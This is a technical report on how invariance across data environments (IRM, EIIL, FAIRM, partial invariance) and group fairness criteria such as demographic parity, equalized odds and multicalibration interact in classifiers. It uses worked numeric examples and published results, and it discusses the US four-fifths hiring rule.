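# Classifiers that must be invariant across environments and fair between groups: how the two constraints interact, and what parity costs in accuracy

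## What do invariance across environments and parity between groups each require?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether an image shows someone cooking or whether a job applicant would do the work well. Developers usually gather examples whose correct category they already know, and a learning algorithm searches for the sorting rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples. The examples might come from three hospitals over two years, but people then use the classifier in other places and later years.

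Invariance requires a classifier to rely only on patterns that hold in every environment where it may have to work. Group fairness requires it to treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure, and is called parity when the measure is how often each group gets a positive decision. Invariance and fairness each have several definitions that are easily confused, and whether the two requirements help or hinder each other depends a good deal on which definitions one picks.

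### Why anyone asks for either

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts whether a person pictured in a kitchen is cooking. It is trained on photographs in which most of the men are not cooking, then applied to artworks in which most of the men are cooking.

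The artworks differ from the photographs in two ways. They look different, so a classifier that recognizes a pan by the glint of metal may miss one in watercolour. The link between sex and cooking is also reversed. In the photographs, being male was real evidence against cooking, and an algorithm that minimizes average error will use any evidence that lowers it. On the artworks the same rule produces errors, mostly for men who cook. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with more at stake, in which a face recognition system trained on high-resolution studio portraits becomes less accurate and more biased when the police or a shop run it on grainy surveillance footage.

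Invariance is a response to the way ordinary training works. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error, and nothing in that procedure favours a lasting pattern over a local one. A developer with data from several sources can do better, at least in principle. If a pattern holds in one hospital and reverses in the next, that is a reason not to rely on it in a third. Training on several sources so as to perform well in one never seen goes by the name of domain generalization. (When the developer has at least some data from the place of use, the usual name is domain adaptation, and the problem is easier.)

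Parity has a different motive. A classifier that screens people for jobs or loans affects who gets them, and the examples it learns from may record past discrimination. If a firm's managers used to mark women down, the label "good employee" reflects their judgement, and a classifier can predict those labels very accurately and still mark women down. One way to detect this is to ignore the labels and compare how often the classifier accepts people from each group.

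US federal agencies have long used a test of this kind for hiring. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must usually show that the procedure is valid for the job. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

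As of late 2026 the rule's legal standing is shaky. The Justice Department concluded in June that the guidelines violate the Constitution; OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring regulations; and by October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its guidance to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Liability for unequal outcomes would survive the withdrawal because it rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a statute that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

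### The basic quantities

An environment, $E$, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one city or one year. Many papers call it a "domain". Zhao and colleagues define it as a joint distribution over the input $X$ (an image or the contents of a patient's file), the group $A$ and the label $Y$. Two hospitals in different countries are therefore a single environment if their patients, groups and diagnoses follow the same joint distribution. A hospital that buys a new scanner counts as two environments, one before the purchase and one after. The target environment is the one where the classifier will be used. Unless stated otherwise, the developer has no data from it.

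A group is a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Here $A$ denotes the attribute, although Zhao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues write $Z$. The label $Y$ is the outcome the classifier has to predict, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's decision. The base rate of a group, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of its members whose true label is positive, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$.

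A modern classifier first computes a representation of the input, $Z$, a set of internal features such as a few hundred numbers that summarize an image. It then bases its prediction on those features alone. Most methods for achieving invariance or parity therefore act on the representation, because if it contains no information about the hospital or the patient's sex, the prediction cannot depend on either.

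### Three definitions of invariance

Each definition is a statement of statistical independence. The notation $U \perp V$ means that knowing $V$ does not change the probabilities of $U$, and $U \perp V \mid W$ means that this holds among cases with the same value of $W$.

Marginal invariance, $Z \perp E$, requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, so seeing a patient's representation would not help anyone guess which hospital the patient came from. In the kitchen case, a feature that records brushwork fails this requirement, as it should. But if one hospital treats far more sick patients than another, a feature that separates the sick from the healthy also fails, because it takes its "sick" values more often at the first hospital. A developer who insists on marginal invariance therefore has to make the most useful feature available less informative.

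Class-conditional invariance, $Z \perp E \mid Y$, avoids this by requiring representations to have the same distribution across environments within each class. If the environments are hospitals, the distribution for sick patients must be the same at every hospital, and likewise for healthy patients, but the proportion of patients who are sick can vary.

Predictive invariance, $Y \perp E \mid Z$, conditions on the representation rather than the label. A given value of $Z$ must imply the same chance of a positive label in every environment. The sex of the person in the kitchen fails this requirement, because men are unlikely to be cooking in the photographs and likely to be cooking in the artworks. The definition is appealing because one fixed rule for turning $Z$ into a prediction is then correct in every environment. It is also demanding, since even a test with the same error rates everywhere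 can fail it. Suppose a blood test detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in every hospital. This test satisfies class-conditional invariance, but most of its positive results are false where the disease is rare and correct where it is common. It fails predictive invariance because a positive result implies a different chance of disease in each place.

A developer can check any of the three only in environments for which there is data. The developer can only assume that an invariance found across four hospitals will extend to a fifth.

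### Three definitions of fairness between groups

Demographic parity, $\hat{Y} \perp A$, requires equal rates of positive predictions in all groups. In this report, "parity" without a qualifier means demographic parity. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' positive prediction rates, and the four-fifths rule sets a tolerance on their ratio. The definition doesn't use true labels, which is an advantage when the labels are suspect. The main objection to it when the labels are sound is that a bank could satisfy it by lending carefully to one group and choosing borrowers at random from the other, as long as it approved both groups at the same rate.

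Equalized odds, $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$, also called separation, requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in all groups. In lending, the approval rate must be the same in every group among applicants who would repay, and also among applicants who would default. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between groups in these rates. The criterion allows selection rates to differ if base rates do. It treats the labels as correct, so it does not remove any prejudice that influenced them.

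Sufficiency, $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$, requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. If the classifier outputs a score instead of a yes or no, the score replaces $\hat{Y}$, and the criterion is closely related to calibration by group. A doctor who sees "70% risk", for example, should not have to look up the patient's race to interpret it. But sufficiency does not guarantee equal error rates. A classifier can satisfy it and still miss a much larger share of sick patients in one group than in the other.

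### One flag and two groups

A small invented example makes the differences concrete. There are two groups, 0 and 1, and two environments. The only input is a binary flag, which could be the blood test above. The flag is up for 80% of positives and for 20% of negatives, in every group and every environment. The classifier predicts positive when the flag is up. Only the base rates vary:

| | Base rate, group 0 | Base rate, group 1 |
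|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Environment 2 | 50% | 10% |

Of every 1,000 people from group 0 in environment 1, 500 are positive and 500 are negative. The flag is up for 400 of the positives and 100 of the negatives. The classifier predicts positive when the flag is up, so it makes 500 positive predictions, of which 400 are correct. It also classifies 400 of the negatives correctly, so 800 of its 1,000 predictions are correct.

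In group 1, 300 of 1,000 people are positive. The flag is up for 240 of them and for 140 of the 700 negatives. That makes 380 positive predictions, 240 of them correct, and again 800 correct decisions in all (240 positives and 560 negatives).

| Environment 1 | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive prediction rate | 50% | 38% |
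| Share of positive predictions that are right | 80% | 63% |
| Share of negative predictions that are wrong | 20% | 10% |

The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, and it satisfies equalized odds exactly because the flag works the same way in both. It fails the other two standard definitions of fairness. Demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points. Sufficiency fails because a positive prediction is right four times in five for group 0 but fewer than two times in three for group 1.

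In environment 1, no other rule based on the flag and the group makes fewer mistakes than this classifier, because in both groups most people with a raised flag are positive and most people without one are negative. Both of its failures come from the base rates. In a group with base rate $p$, the flag is raised at a rate of $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, so two groups with different values of $p$ must have different rates. Closing the gap requires overriding the flag for some people, which reduces accuracy.

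If these were hiring decisions, the ratio of selection rates would be 38/50, or 0.76, just under the four-fifths threshold. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same 12-point gap between rates of 90% and 78% would pass. Lin and colleagues apply the 80% threshold to data instead of decisions. They divide one group's base rate by the other's, invert the ratio if it exceeds 1, and count a dataset as fair at 0.8 or above. Environment 1 scores 30/50, or 0.6, on that measure. The labels are further from parity than the classifier is because an imperfect flag shrinks the difference between the groups.

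### How environments can differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the training environments and the target. Zhao and colleagues list five kinds. The table includes these and group-specific prevalence shift, which is needed for the running example. The superscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for a training (source) environment and the target.

| Shift | What changes | In symbols | A hospital case |
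|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The distribution of inputs | $P^s(X) \neq P^t(X)$ | A new scanner makes darker images |
| Label | The overall share of positives | $P^s(Y) \neq P^t(Y)$ | Flu season begins |
| Concept | The chance of a positive label for a given input | $P^s(Y \mid X) \neq P^t(Y \mid X)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease |
| Demographic | The mix of groups | $P^s(A) \neq P^t(A)$ | The new hospital treats more women |
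| Dependence | The association between group and label | $P^s(Y \mid A) \neq P^t(Y \mid A)$ with $P(A)$ unchanged, or $P^s(A \mid Y) \neq P^t(A \mid Y)$ with $P(Y)$ unchanged | A disease once commoner in men is now as common in women |
| Group-specific prevalence | Base rates, by group | $P^s(Y \mid A) \neq P^t(Y \mid A)$ with $P(X \mid Y, A)$ unchanged | An outbreak hits one group, and its symptoms are the usual ones |

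Names and definitions vary from paper to paper. Lin and colleagues call label shift "semantic shift" and dependence shift "correlation shift". Many statisticians reserve "covariate shift" for cases where the inputs change and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, whereas Zhao and colleagues require only that the inputs change. For correlation shift, Lin and colleagues require only that the joint distribution of label and group differ, so a change in the mix of groups is enough. Zhao and colleagues hold either the group sizes or the overall share of positives fixed, which mostly excludes such cases. But if the groups have equal base rates, a change in group sizes alone still meets the condition with the share of positives fixed, although group and label have no association before or after. An equal rise in both base rates meets the condition with group sizes fixed, although the difference between the base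 rates stays the same. These are corner cases, but they are a reason to check what has changed before relying on the name of a shift.

The kinds of shift overlap, and a single change can produce five of the six in the table, all except demographic shift. In the running example, the two groups are the same size in both environments, and the only change from environment 1 to environment 2 is that the base rate of group 1 falls from 30% to 10%. This is a group-specific prevalence shift by construction, since the flag still goes up for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. Because group sizes are fixed, it is also a dependence shift. It is a label shift because the overall share of positives drops from 40% to 30%. The flag goes up less often, so the distribution of inputs changes, and a raised flag is less often right, so the chance of a positive label given the input changes too.

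The same fall in the base rate distinguishes the three invariances. If the flag is used as the representation, class-conditional invariance still holds after the fall, but marginal and predictive invariance both fail. The effect on the fairness criteria in environment 2 requires a separate calculation.

Associations between group and label do vary in real data. Lin and colleagues collected 100,000 images of faces in four visual styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and had people annotate each image for attributes such as sex, age, glasses and smiling. The correlations between attributes and the ratios of base rates both differed substantially from one style to another. The styles are a stand-in for the hospitals and cities that people worry about in practice, and part of the variation must come from which pictures the team happened to collect, but the team did not create the differences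 deliberately.

### Both demands in one formula

To combine the two demands one needs a measure of unfairness that a training algorithm can work with. Zhao and colleagues use the following, here with the groups coded 0 and 1 and with $p$ as the proportion of people in group 1:

$$\rho(\hat{Y}, A) = \left| \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{A - p}{p(1-p)} \, \hat{Y} \right] \right|$$

In the formula, a positive prediction for someone in group 1 adds $1/p$ to the sum, a positive prediction for someone in group 0 subtracts $1/(1-p)$, and a negative prediction adds nothing. The average over everyone is the positive prediction rate of group 1 minus that of group 0, and its absolute value, $\rho$, is the parity gap. In environment 1, with groups of equal size, this average is $0.38 - 0.50 = -0.12$, so $\rho$ is 0.12. This form is useful because it is a simple average over cases, which an algorithm can estimate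 from a sample. It also works when a smooth score replaces the yes-or-no decision, so the algorithm can reduce $\rho$ by making small adjustments to the model.

The joint problem is then to find the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \ell\big(f(X^e), Y^e\big) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho\big(f(X^e), A^e\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

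Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all environments and $\ell$ is a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the expectation is the error rate. The solution is the classifier with the lowest expected loss in its worst environment, among those with no parity gap in any environment. A constraint on the equalized-odds gap could replace the one on $\rho$.

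The maximum is used because the average over environments can be good even when predictions for one hospital are very poor. The constraint applies to each environment separately for a similar reason. If a firm hires 60% of male and 40% of female applicants in one city and does the reverse in another city of the same size, its pooled figures show no gap, even though each city has a gap of 20 percentage points.

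A classifier that rejects everyone always satisfies the constraint, because its parity gap is zero in every environment, including unseen ones. In environment 1, with equal groups, it would misclassify 40% of people, against 20% for the flag. The harder part is that $\mathcal{E}$ includes the target environment, from which the developer has no data. Zhao and colleagues take the maximum over all environments, but they write the loss and the constraint for the training environments, the only ones where either can be measured. To extend the loss and constraint to the target environment, they need an assumption about how it may differ, and they assume that covariate shift and dependence shift account for the whole difference.

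## Is a demographic group just another environment?

The definitions of invariance across environments and fairness between groups are nearly identical. Each requires some distribution to stay the same across the values of a variable, which is the environment $E$ for invariance and the group $A$ for fairness. A developer with a good method for one might therefore hope to reuse it for the other, for example by treating women and men as if they were patients from two different hospitals.

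Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) raised this idea in passing at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where a student in an imaginary conversation suggests treating groups as environments, so that the best way to treat people with similar relevant features would be the same in every group. They did not say which kind of fairness this would achieve. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) worked that out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* and included a table that pairs methods from the two fields.

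### Putting group in place of environment

| Invariance | With $A$ in place of $E$ | Resulting fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, $Z \perp E$ | $Z \perp A$ | Demographic parity |
| Class-conditional, $Z \perp E \mid Y$ | $Z \perp A \mid Y$ | Equalized odds |
| Predictive, $Y \perp E \mid Z$ | $Y \perp A \mid Z$ | Sufficiency, for scores |

If a representation has the same distribution for men and women, so does anything computed from it alone, including the decision. Positive predictions are then equally common in both groups, which is demographic parity. But a classifier can also reach parity with a representation that reveals everyone's sex, for example by using a lower cutoff for one group. According to Creager and colleagues, early work on fair representations took its penalties from domain adaptation, where they were used to hide which source an example came from.

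The same argument applies within each class. If sick men and sick women have the same distribution of representations, the classifier detects the disease equally often in both groups. If healthy men and healthy women also share a distribution, their false positive rates match too, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

With groups in place of environments, predictive invariance means that a given value of $Z$ implies the same chance of a positive label in every group. A score equal to this chance is sufficient, but a yes-or-no decision based on the score may not be. Suppose the cutoff is 50%, everyone above it in one group has a score of 90%, and everyone above it in the other has a score of 60%. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but 90% of the accepted people in the first group have positive labels, compared with 60% in the second.

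Creager and colleagues also cite Liu and others (2019), who showed theoretically that ordinary training tends to produce sufficient scores without any fairness constraint. The proof assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. Still, it suggests that predictive invariance between groups needs less change to ordinary training than the other two requirements do.

### How Invariant Risk Minimization works

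Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is the best-known method for predictive invariance. It searches for a representation on which a single final rule is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

Here $\Phi$ computes the representation $Z = \Phi(X)$, the rule $w$ turns $Z$ into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The problem has two levels. For a given representation, the inner level finds the best rule in each environment separately and checks that $w$ is among the best in all of them. The outer level picks the representation with the lowest total loss from those that pass. Without the outer level, the method could select a useless representation, since a constant representation passes whenever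 the share of positives is the same in every environment.

For the usual losses, the best rule outputs the average label among cases with the same $Z$. If labels are 0 and 1, that average is the probability of a positive label given $Z$, so one rule can be best in every environment only if this probability is the same in all of them.

The exact problem is very hard to solve because every check on a candidate representation is an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ output the prediction directly, multiplies it by a number $w$ that stays at 1, and adds a penalty:

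$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled up slightly. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling would lower the loss in any of them. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much average accuracy to give up for a smaller penalty.

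Their demonstration used handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is wrong 90% of the time in the test.

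*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two binary inputs, shape and colour, so the penalty can be worked out by hand. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and a model predicts $c$ for one colour and $-c$ for the other. With a loss of half the squared error, the derivative is $c^2 - 0.6c$ in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and $c^2 - 0.8c$ where it is right 90% of the time. The first is zero at $c = 0.6$ and the second at $c = 0.8$, so no nonzero $c$ makes both zero. Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, and a model that uses only shape has no penalty at $c = 0.5$. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore favours shape over colour.

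In the experiment with real images, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given only grayscale images scored 73.0% in the test, and the random label flips capped accuracy at 75%.

### When the invariances disagree

Results on the colored digits cannot distinguish predictive invariance from class-conditional invariance. As Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, a class-conditional method could in principle do equally well on them, because the mix of digits and the share of positive labels are the same in every environment.

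In the running example, the base rate of group 1 falls between environments while the flag's error rates stay the same, so the share of flagged people who are positive changes. Among 2,000 people in environment 1, half from each group, the flag is up for 880, of whom 640 (72.7%) are positive. Among the same number in environment 2, it is up for 760, of whom 480 (63.2%) are positive. IRM would penalize the flag because its relation to the label changes between environments, which is also why it penalizes colour.

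The only other representation one can make from a single flag is a constant, and that fails too because the overall share of positives also changes, so the exact IRM problem has no solution here. This seems the wrong result for a test that works equally well in both places, and a developer who learned the new base rates could correct the probabilities.

A score can also be predictively invariant but fail class-conditional invariance. Suppose a risk score of 70 means a 70% chance of disease in every hospital, but one hospital receives more high-risk patients. Its sick patients will tend to have higher scores than sick patients elsewhere.

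When the environments are demographic groups, choosing between these methods means choosing between sufficiency and equalized odds, which generally cannot both hold if base rates differ between the groups.

### Failures of the penalty

Even where predictive invariance is the right goal, IRMv1 may not reach it. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers in the two-input problem so that shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. In the test environment, a predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.18, ordinary training gives 0.28, and the idealized form of IRMv1, with unlimited data, gives 0.38.

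This happens because the penalty measures one average per environment, and errors can cancel in an average. The flawed predictor outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to a positive label, and 0.29 when only shape does. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The predictor is therefore overconfident where the two inputs agree and underconfident where they disagree, and these errors cancel exactly in each environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

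All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers in this problem, so the failure affects their probabilities but not their accuracy. It still matters when IRM is used for fairness, because sufficiency is a requirement on probabilities. The cancellation also occurs on the training environments, so it can occur when the environments are two groups.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies across environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, IRM relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those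 features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one. Images and medical records can easily have hundreds of varying features, but few developers have data from hundreds of hospitals.

The result for nonlinear data is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and looks almost identical to the ideal one on the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all cases from a sufficiently different environment. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. They prove that such a predictor exists but don't show that training will find it. They also assume that the share of positives is the same in every environment, so their analysis doesn't cover the problem of differing base rates.

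Work from 2025 mostly tries to repair the method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) attributes part of IRMv1's weakness to training environments that are too similar, and reformulates the penalty to extrapolate beyond them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reports the same lack of diversity in a newer variant, and lets the strength of the penalty change during training. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite fault, "over-invariance", in which a crude constraint also damages useful invariant features. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats IRM as an approximation to predictive invariance and calculates its predictor's worst-case performance. None of these papers treats a small training penalty as a guarantee for a new environment.

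### Finding environments nobody has labelled

IRM also requires a record of which environment each example came from, and often there isn't one. Fairness researchers had already faced this problem, since law or privacy may prevent a developer from collecting data on race. Several of their methods search the data for the subgroups that a model serves worst, without using group labels. Creager and colleagues adapted this idea to environments in "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL).

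EIIL starts with a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way. Keeping that model fixed, it splits the training examples into two parts so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the true labels differs as much as possible between them. It then trains a new model from scratch, using the two parts as environments for IRM or another method. With 0/1 labels, a simple way to make the split is to group examples that get about the same score from the reference model, then put each group's positives in one part and its negatives in the other. If the reference model is very confident, this roughly separates its correct predictions from its mistakes.

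On the colored digits, the reference model predicts from color, so the ideal split puts the images whose color matches the label in one part and the rest in the other. The share of red images with a positive label then differs by 100 percentage points between the two parts, compared with only 10 points between the environments that came with the dataset. The inferred environments can therefore be better for training than the real ones, and in the experiment they were slightly better.

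| Dataset | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary training | EIIL | Method given the environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Test environment | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Adult-Confounded | Test set | 31.1% | 78.8% | |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the bird. The worst group is water birds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Adult-Confounded is census data that Creager and colleagues resampled so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training set, with the figures reversed in the test set. On this dataset, EIIL's scores were much better calibrated than those of a fairness method designed for unknown groups, which reached 61.3% accuracy.

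On CivilComments, a dataset of internet comments labeled for toxicity, the method improved worst-group accuracy without discovering any hidden groups. The tuning procedure selected a reference model that gave every comment the same label. Splitting the data by that model's mistakes therefore only separated toxic from non-toxic comments, as Creager and colleagues report in an appendix.

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the digit labels, ordinary training learned shape instead of colour, the spurious feature. EIIL's split of the data then no longer isolated colour, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that had seen the data only once, perhaps because networks learn the background early. Someone who doesn't know what the spurious feature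 is will find it hard to tell whether a reference model relies on it.

### Does invariance across environments reduce unfairness between groups?

Most work so far uses demographic groups as the environments. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two separate, applying IRM across environments and measuring fairness between groups. Its data are comments on news articles, which annotators had marked for toxicity and for whether they concerned certain identities.

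For each identity they built three environments of equal size. Half the comments in each were toxic, and half concerned the identity. Of the comments about the identity, 80% and 90% were toxic in the two training environments, but only 10% were in the test environment. They trained a simple linear classifier on numerical summaries of the text, once in the ordinary way and once with the IRM penalty. The table gives percentages in the test environment, first for ordinary training and then for IRM. The equalized-odds gap here is the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

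| Identity | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

For three of the four identities, IRM improved both accuracy and equalized odds, though its accuracy in the training environments was about 4 to 6 points lower. One would expect this if the unfairness came from a correlation that varies between environments.

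The parity gap is close to meaningless in this design. In the test environment, 10% of the comments about the identity and 90% of the other comments are toxic, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 80 points. The gaps in the table are small partly because both classifiers make many mistakes.

Adragna and colleagues also checked why IRM helped. Giving the classifiers an explicit marker for the identity lowered accuracy in the test environment by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training but by only 1.5 to 6 points with IRM, so IRM was relying less on the identity. They then compared representing a comment by the sum of its word vectors and by their mean. Only the sum preserves information about length. IRM scored 62.3% with the sum but 50%, the same as guessing, with the mean. IRM was probably relying on comment length instead, because length predicted toxicity about equally well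 in both training environments.

That pattern is invariant across the data, and it is probably fairer than judging a comment by whom it is about. But it would be of little use on a site that limits comment length. The results are also optimistic, because Adragna and colleagues chose the training settings by their accuracy in the test environment.

### Multicalibration and FAIRM

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, made the correspondence into a single method by letting environments be hospitals, demographic groups or both. Their measure of fairness is multicalibration, a stronger relative of sufficiency. A predictor $f$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if

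$$\left| \, \mathbb{E}\left[ Y^e - f(X^e) \mid f(X^e) = v \right] \right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every environment } e \text{ and every score } v$$

When $\alpha = 0$, 70% of the cases given a score of 70% must be positive in every environment. Sufficiency requires only that this share be the same in every environment, so 60% everywhere would also satisfy it.

Li and Zhang say that multicalibration has no trade-off with accuracy. The usual reason is that if group membership can be determined from the input, the most accurate probabilities are already multicalibrated. In environment 1 of the running example, a predictor that sees both the flag and the group can give flagged people scores of 80% or 63%, and unflagged people 20% or 10%, depending on their group. These are the correct probabilities, so the predictor is multicalibrated and loses no accuracy. It still makes positive predictions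 for 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Multicalibration avoids the loss of accuracy that parity usually causes because it does not require these rates to be equal.

The argument depends on the predictor taking the group as an input. If its only input is the flag, it has to give all flagged people the same score, 72.7%, which is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1. FAIRM doesn't take the environment as an input, so it has to discard features whose relationship to the outcome varies across environments, which can reduce accuracy.

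It chooses representations by two conditions. For every final rule $u$ that the developer allows, these two averages must be the same in all training environments:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ u(\Phi(X^e)) \, Y^e \right] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ u(\Phi(X^e))^2 \right]$$

The expected squared error of a rule with prediction $u$ is $\mathbb{E}[u^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[uY] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. The conditions hold the first two terms constant across environments, and the third does not depend on the rule, so the best rule in one environment is best in all of them. Since the conditions do not involve the final rule $w$, the algorithm can first discard the representations that fail them and then fit the most accurate predictor on the rest.

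These conditions are strict. If $u$ may be any function, the second implies marginal invariance, because $u$ could be 1 on any set of representations and 0 elsewhere. The first requires the same average label in every environment, because $u$ could be 1 everywhere. Li and Zhang list equal average labels as one way to ensure that their problem has a solution, and their theory for linear models assumes an average of zero in every training environment. When the environments are groups, the condition of equal average labels covers only the cases where base rates do not differ.

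The guarantee extends to new environments only under a diversity assumption. Any representation that violates the two conditions somewhere in the full set of environments must also violate them among the training environments. FAIRM then finds the same predictor as it would with data from every environment. More varied training data make the assumption more plausible, but a developer cannot verify it without data from the missing environments.

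FAIRM showed only a small benefit in the image experiments. Li and Zhang added a frame to images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and the frame's shade matched the label 90% and 60% of the time in the training environments. When the match fell to 20%, FAIRM's error rate was 1.48% and that of ordinary training was 1.53%. In a second task, with 0s and 6s, the shade matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 40% in the other. FAIRM had an error rate of 0.98% in all three test environments, while ordinary training ranged from 0.72% to 1.19%, doing better where the frame still predicted the label well and worse where it was misleading. FAIRM did better in simulations with 400 features and 4 to 12 training environments, and improved as the number of environments grew. But the fairness measure in those simulations was the average error in the worst environment, and a predictor can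 do well on that while its individual scores are badly calibrated.

### Requiring invariance only among similar environments

Many of these difficulties arise because full invariance rules out any feature whose meaning varies between environments. Suppose a symptom is strong evidence of a disease in tropical hospitals and weak evidence elsewhere. IRM would tend to discard it, although it is useful in both places. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) proposes dividing the training environments into sets of similar ones and requiring invariance only within each set. The classifier can then use the symptom, but not a feature whose meaning varies among the tropical hospitals. But the developer must know how to divide the environments and which set the target environment belongs to.

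*Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (2021) tested an earlier form of the idea. The method was only marginally better than IRM and ordinary training when environments had little in common. When they overlapped more, changing the size of the sets let the developer choose between lower average error and more equal error. Fairness here is between environments, as the workshop version, *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, makes clear.

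Partial invariance is reasonable when the environments are hospitals, but it is poorly suited to demographic groups. If men form one set and women another, the method imposes no constraint between the two sets, so it may permit the difference that a fairness constraint was meant to remove.

### Where the analogy breaks

Demographic groups are usually known in training and appear again in use. A developer who wants equal treatment of men and women can collect data on both and measure the gap, whereas the target hospital is new by definition. Much of the trouble with IRM comes from having to handle new environments. It requires more training environments than varying features so that an invariance will extend to environments nobody has seen. If the only environments are two groups, and both are in the data, the classifier doesn't have to extrapolate to a new one.

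The developer can also use the group as an input, where the law allows it. Doing so made the running example multicalibrated without losing accuracy. The developer can't do the same for a new hospital, because the training data contain no examples from it.

The two constraints also have different purposes. Invariance across environments is a means to accuracy in the target environment, so it would be unnecessary if ordinary training did just as well there. People may want parity between groups for its own sake, even from a classifier that makes no mistakes.

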